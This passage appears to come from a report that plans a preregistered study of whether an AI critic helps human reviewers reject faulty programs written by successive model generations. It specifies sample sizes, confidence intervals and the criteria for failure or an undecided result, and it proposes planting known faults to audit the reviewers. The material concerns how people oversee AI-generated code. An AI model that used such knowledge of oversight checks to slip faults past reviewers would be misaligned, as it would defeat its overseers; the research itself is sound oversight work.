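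Before the next model appears, the researchers register a prediction based on the first three generations, for example that the critic will reduce wrongful acceptances by at least 10 percentage points, from 40% to 30% or lower. When the model arrives, they recruit 150 new reviewers for each protocol, half from each experience level. Each reviewer judges four faulty programs, giving 600 verdicts per protocol. If each person's verdicts are somewhat correlated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between protocols would extend about six percentage points on either side of the estimate.

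The forecast fails, and the result counts against transfer, if the whole interval lies below 10 points, which means an observed reduction of less than about 4 points. This would happen almost nine times in ten if the critic made no difference, but only about once in 40 if the true reduction were exactly 10 points. An observed reduction between 4 and 16 points would leave the forecast undecided, and the researchers should say so in advance so that they don't later count it as a success.

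Two other results would count against transfer even if the forecast came true. First, the critic's benefit might disappear for the programs chosen from 64 attempts, and it would then probably not survive training. Second, reviewers might reject more faulty programs without being able to name the faults, while also rejecting more correct programs.

If the forecast succeeds, the company has reason to expect the critic to help with a similar model on similar software, and can register a new forecast for the generation after that. It can continue for as long as the specialists still recognise the faults. The company could check whether they do by planting known faults in some of the programs and recording how many the specialists miss.
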